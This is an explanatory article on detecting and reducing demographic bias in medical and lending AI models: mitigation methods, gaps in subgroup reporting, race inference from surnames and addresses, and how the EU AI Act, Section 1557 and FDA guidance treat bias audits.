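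Removal also has some theoretical support. Zhao and Gordon show that matching the two groups' embeddings helps bring their overall error rates together if the best way to make a prediction is nearly the same in both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that equal overall error rates, unlike demographic parity, are compatible with perfect prediction even when prevalence differs between groups.

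### Better labels

Removing an attribute can't correct a wrong label. In the earlier example, where doctors missed mild cases in one group, removing the attribute would only spread their mistakes over both groups, whereas correct labels would let the model find every mild case. Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias in their models by predicting chronic conditions instead of costs, without removing anything from the inputs.

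Better labels usually cost more, because someone has to review images again or collect test results. They also won't help if the labels are already right and the model is using a shortcut.

### Balanced or matched training data

A model is less likely to use an attribute as a shortcut if the attribute doesn't predict the label in the training data. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this by training a classifier to sort tweets in African American English and Standard American English into happy and sad. They varied the share of happy tweets written in African American English and gave the sad tweets the opposite mix.

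| Mix of dialects in the happy tweets | Erasure | Accuracy | Gap in true-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | No | 84% | 0.45 |
| 80% / 20% | Yes | 67% | 0.15 |
| 50% / 50% | No | 76% | 0.19 |
| 50% / 50% | Yes | 75% | 0.16 |

Training on balanced data without erasure left a gap nearly as small as training on skewed data with erasure, and accuracy was higher. The accuracies aren't strictly comparable, because recognizing the dialect raises a classifier's accuracy when the tweets are skewed. Erasure added little once the data were balanced.

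Matching patients by age, as Brown and colleagues did, follows the same idea. However, it usually means discarding data, and the predicted risks may no longer fit the real population. Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group, and developers discard ill patients until the prevalence is 10%. The odds of having the disease are then 3.86 times as high in the real group as in the reduced data (0.429 compared with 0.111). If the model gives a patient from that group a risk of 20%, which is odds of 0.25, the patient's true odds are 0.96, which is a risk of 49%. Developers can correct for this, but only if they know the patient's group.

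### Choosing a model by its worst group

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best average result. They can instead calculate the AUROC or error rate for each group and keep the version that does best in its worst-performing group. This is safer than choosing the version with the smallest gap between groups. Suppose one version has AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.84 in two groups, and another has 0.82 in both. The second has no gap but performs worse in both groups. Lawyers and computer scientists call this leveling down, and the ECG foundation model in the previous section came close to it.

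The method needs a record of each person's group and enough cases in every group. If a group has only 20 ill patients, its AUROC will vary so much by chance that the choice of version may be close to random. A version that does well for every group at one hospital also may not do so at another, just as the small gaps in Boston often didn't carry over to other archives.

### Using the attribute openly

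The remaining option is to give the model the attribute or use it when setting thresholds. In the earlier example of a biased music test, adding gender to the data made the average prediction fairer. When a developer needs only equal error rates at one cutoff, Parikh and colleagues suggest adjusting thresholds after training, because matching whole distributions of embeddings is a much stricter requirement.

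Separate thresholds can equalize one error rate while making another worse. In the earlier example of blurry images, lowering the second group's threshold from 1 to 0.5 raises its detection rate from 69% to 84%, the same as the first group's, but also raises its false-alarm rate from 16% to 31%. Equalizing both rates would require worse predictions for the first group. Only sharper images would help the second group without making results worse for anyone.

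When a model uses a demographic trait openly, people can see and challenge that use, whereas a network that infers someone's age from an X-ray adjusts for age without anyone knowing. But open use isn't always legal. US lenders generally can't use an applicant's race or sex, so they have to rely on better labels, different features and choosing among models. In medicine, using age or sex is usually easier to justify than using race, which often stands in for income, neighborhood or past care that a hospital could measure directly.

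## What does an audit need, and who must carry one out?

To check a model for hidden racial bias, an auditor usually needs to know the race of each patient in the test data. Probes, G-AUDIT and comparisons of error rates between groups all require this information, and many developers don't have it. Wang and colleagues point out that EU data protection law restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Some people also withhold their gender in health surveys, for privacy or because it seems irrelevant to them.

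### How often studies report patient demographics

Researchers who have the records often leave them out of their results. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products.

| Characteristic | Studies that gave the number of patients in each group | Studies that also gave the product's results for each group |
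|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age group | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |
| Any of the three | 392 of 545 | 77 |

The row for sex leaves out 92 studies of organs such as the breast and prostate. The 77 studies in the last row cover only 52 of the products.

Neither newer studies nor those funded by the manufacturer were significantly more likely to give results by group. The search ended in November 2024, so it would miss any improvement since then.

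Reporting is also patchy elsewhere. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 58.6% of studies from 2020 to 2023 reported patients' sex or gender and 35.8% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* looked at software approved in Japan and found no product with results by age, sex or ethnicity, although three had results by scanner manufacturer.

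### What an overall result can hide

Walston and colleagues calculate how badly a product could work for one group without contradicting its overall result. If it detects a share S of all cases, and the group makes up a share x of the ill patients, the lowest possible detection rate for the group is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This is the rate if every missed case belongs to that group. For example, if a product detects 84% of cases and 47% of the ill patients are women, it could be detecting only 66% of cases in women. The table uses each group's typical share of patients in the studies that reported race, and assumes its share of the ill patients is the same.

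| Group | Share of patients | Lowest possible rate if the overall rate is 85% | If it is 90% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8% | 77% | 85% | 92% |
| Asian | 14.0% | 0% | 29% | 64% |
| Black | 9.8% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Hispanic | 6.8% | 0% | 0% | 26% |

These figures are limits rather than estimates. A product that detects 90% of cases is very unlikely to miss every case in Black patients, but the overall detection rate alone can't rule out a large gap between groups.

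Reporting results by group helps only if the groups are large enough. Suppose a product detects 95% of tuberculosis cases in one sex and 85% in the other. According to a formula in Walston and colleagues' supplement, a study needs about 140 patients of each sex with tuberculosis to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If 10% of the people tested have tuberculosis, the study must test about 1,400 people of each sex. For a 5-point gap, the same formula gives about 560 patients of each sex with tuberculosis. The researchers estimate that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small to compare women and men.

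### Broad categories can hide a gap

Suppose a hospital records two communities as "Asian", and a model detects 90% of cases in one and 70% in the other. If the first community makes up 80% of the ill Asian patients, the model detects 86% of cases in Asian patients overall. If it also detects 86% in White patients, an audit by race would show no gap. At a hospital where the second community makes up 80% of the ill Asian patients, the same model would detect only 74% of cases in Asian patients, and the audit would show a 12-point gap.

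Physics World reports that a team of radiology and computing experts identified the definition of demographic groups as one of three areas where evaluations of bias can go wrong. Wang and colleagues describe how Gender Shades, an audit of facial analysis software, used skin type instead of race. Racial categories change over time and between places, and people within one category can look very different. The best category depends on the suspected cause of the bias. It might be skin color for a pulse oximeter, or the patient's language for software that reads doctors' notes.

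Finer categories contain fewer patients, which makes gaps between groups harder to detect. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) also notes that research on health care AI covers bias against Black patients most thoroughly and is less complete for other groups.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

Auditors who don't have patients' or customers' race often estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines how often people of each race have a surname with where people of each race live:

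P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(area | race).

Suppose a person has a surname shared by a group that is 40% Black and 60% White, and Black people are three times as likely as White people to live in that person's neighborhood. The odds that the person is Black are (0.4/0.6) × 3 = 2, which is a 67% chance. This calculation assumes that surname and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

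An auditor can then assign each person to the likelier group, or count this person as 0.67 of a Black person and 0.33 of a White person. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can make a bias look either smaller or larger than it is. Two examples show how, each with two equally large groups and a guess that is right for 90% of each:

- A lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and the wrong guesses have nothing to do with who gets approved. The measured rates will be 58% and 42%, so the gap looks like 16 points instead of 20. Counting people fractionally shrinks it further, to 13.
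- A lender approves everyone in one district and nobody in another, and the auditor guesses people's group from their district. The measured gap is 100 points, but the true gap is 80, because a tenth of each group lives in the other district. Here, counting people fractionally gives the right answer.

### Fairness toward a guess

A model can be perfectly fair to the inferred groups and still be unfair to the real ones. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. The lender guesses each person's group from their name and address, and is right for 80 people in each group. Its model approves 70 people in group A and 30 in group B. To achieve demographic parity, the lender adjusts these decisions until it has approved 50 people in each inferred group. It randomly withdraws approvals from people it believes are in group A and gives approvals to rejected applicants it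 believes are in group B.

| Approved applicants | Guessed to be in A | Guessed to be in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 of 100 |
| Group B, before | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 30 of 100 |
| Group A, after | 45 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 60 of 100 |
| Group B, after | 5 of 20 | 35 of 80 | 40 of 100 |

An audit that used the same guesses would find no gap, but the real gap is still 20 points. The model's other features reveal more about people's group than their names and addresses do, so the model still favors the real members of group A within each inferred group.

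Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, call this the plug-in approach and report that it generally fails to achieve fairness. Their alternative uses probabilities instead of a single guess. For a person with features x, they calculate

Δ(x) = P(A | x)/p_A − P(B | x)/p_B,

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. If you multiply each person's prediction by Δ and take the average, you get the true gap between the groups' average predictions, so a developer can narrow the gap without knowing any new applicant's group. But the probabilities must take into account every feature the model uses. In the lending example, probabilities based only on names and addresses would put the original gap at 14 points instead of 40. Estimating the probabilities also requires some people whose group is known.

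### Using partial records

An auditor may not need to know every patient's race. A hospital could ask a random sample of patients their race and compare the model's errors between racial groups in that sample, although the people who agree to answer may differ from those who don't. Walston and colleagues suggest also testing a product on a separate benchmark dataset with known demographics. That could reveal a weakness in the model, but it would miss problems caused by a hospital's own scanners or records.

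Other methods use no demographic records and try to improve results for the people on whom the model performs worst. Wang and colleagues caution that these people may mostly be ones the model happened to misclassify, not members of a disadvantaged group. Tests that use only a model's scores on artificially altered X-rays also need no demographic records.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 partly addresses the problem of missing labels. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination. Article 10(5) lets them process sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct these biases, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough. Developers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have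 corrected the bias.

Article 10 permits the use of such data but doesn't require hospitals to record race or patients to disclose it. Inferring race from names probably doesn't avoid the restrictions, because the result is also information about someone's race. The article doesn't define a proxy, require a test for encoding or say how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The European Commission's original proposal would also have extended the permission to use sensitive data beyond high-risk systems, so developers should check the final wording.

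### Section 1557 in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The government's 2024 rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), applies this to "patient care decision support tools" in § 92.210. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that these tools include paper flowcharts as well as software. Hospitals and other covered organizations have three duties:

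- They must not discriminate through their use of such tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tools they identify.

The ban on discrimination covers every tool, but the duty to identify risky ones depends on whether their inputs measure traits such as age or sex. A chest X-ray model that receives only pixels has no such input, even if its embedding reveals sex almost perfectly. The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would probably fall under that duty because it used age and sex, although the bias they found was racial. The rule therefore leaves it unclear how hard a hospital must look for proxies.

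According to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), a court struck down parts of the rule concerning gender identity, but the other provisions remain in force. Those include Section 92.210.

Another change in 2026 could matter more. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new federal health department rule under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs. The department will no longer use disparate impact, meaning unequal harm from a policy that appears neutral, to determine discrimination under that law. A model that disadvantages Black patients through unnoticed proxies is a typical case of disparate impact. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear whether § 92.210 still covers such a model.

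### What the FDA asks of device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell AI medical devices, but its guidance on demographic data contains only recommendations. According to the consulting firm OPEN MINDS, 2021 guiding principles encouraged representative data, and 2025 guidance suggested that companies report demographic data or explain its absence. Such reports would help reveal groups missing from testing, but they wouldn't show whether a model uses a proxy for a demographic trait.

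Many authorized devices have little public evidence of this kind. Researchers who studied 24 AI devices for dementia found no information about the training or validation data for 12 of them, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorized by December 2025 to registered prospective trials, which enroll patients and follow them over time (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Walston and colleagues stress that neither FDA authorization nor Europe's CE mark shows that a product works fairly for particular groups.

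### Developers or hospitals?

Hospitals and doctors want developers to do more of the testing. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing them are lobbying the FDA to make companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Runquist argues that hospital leaders have the most direct influence over whether AI widens disparities, because they decide what to buy and how to monitor it. He provides sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a product before purchase.

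Developers and hospitals can each run tests that the other often can't. A developer has the embeddings needed for probing and erasure, and can retrain the model. A hospital has its own patients' records and can check whether a model that was fair elsewhere is also fair for those patients. But a small hospital may take years to see 140 ill patients from one minority group. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Walston and colleagues suggest a network of outside laboratories, which could combine data from several hospitals and test products for all of them.
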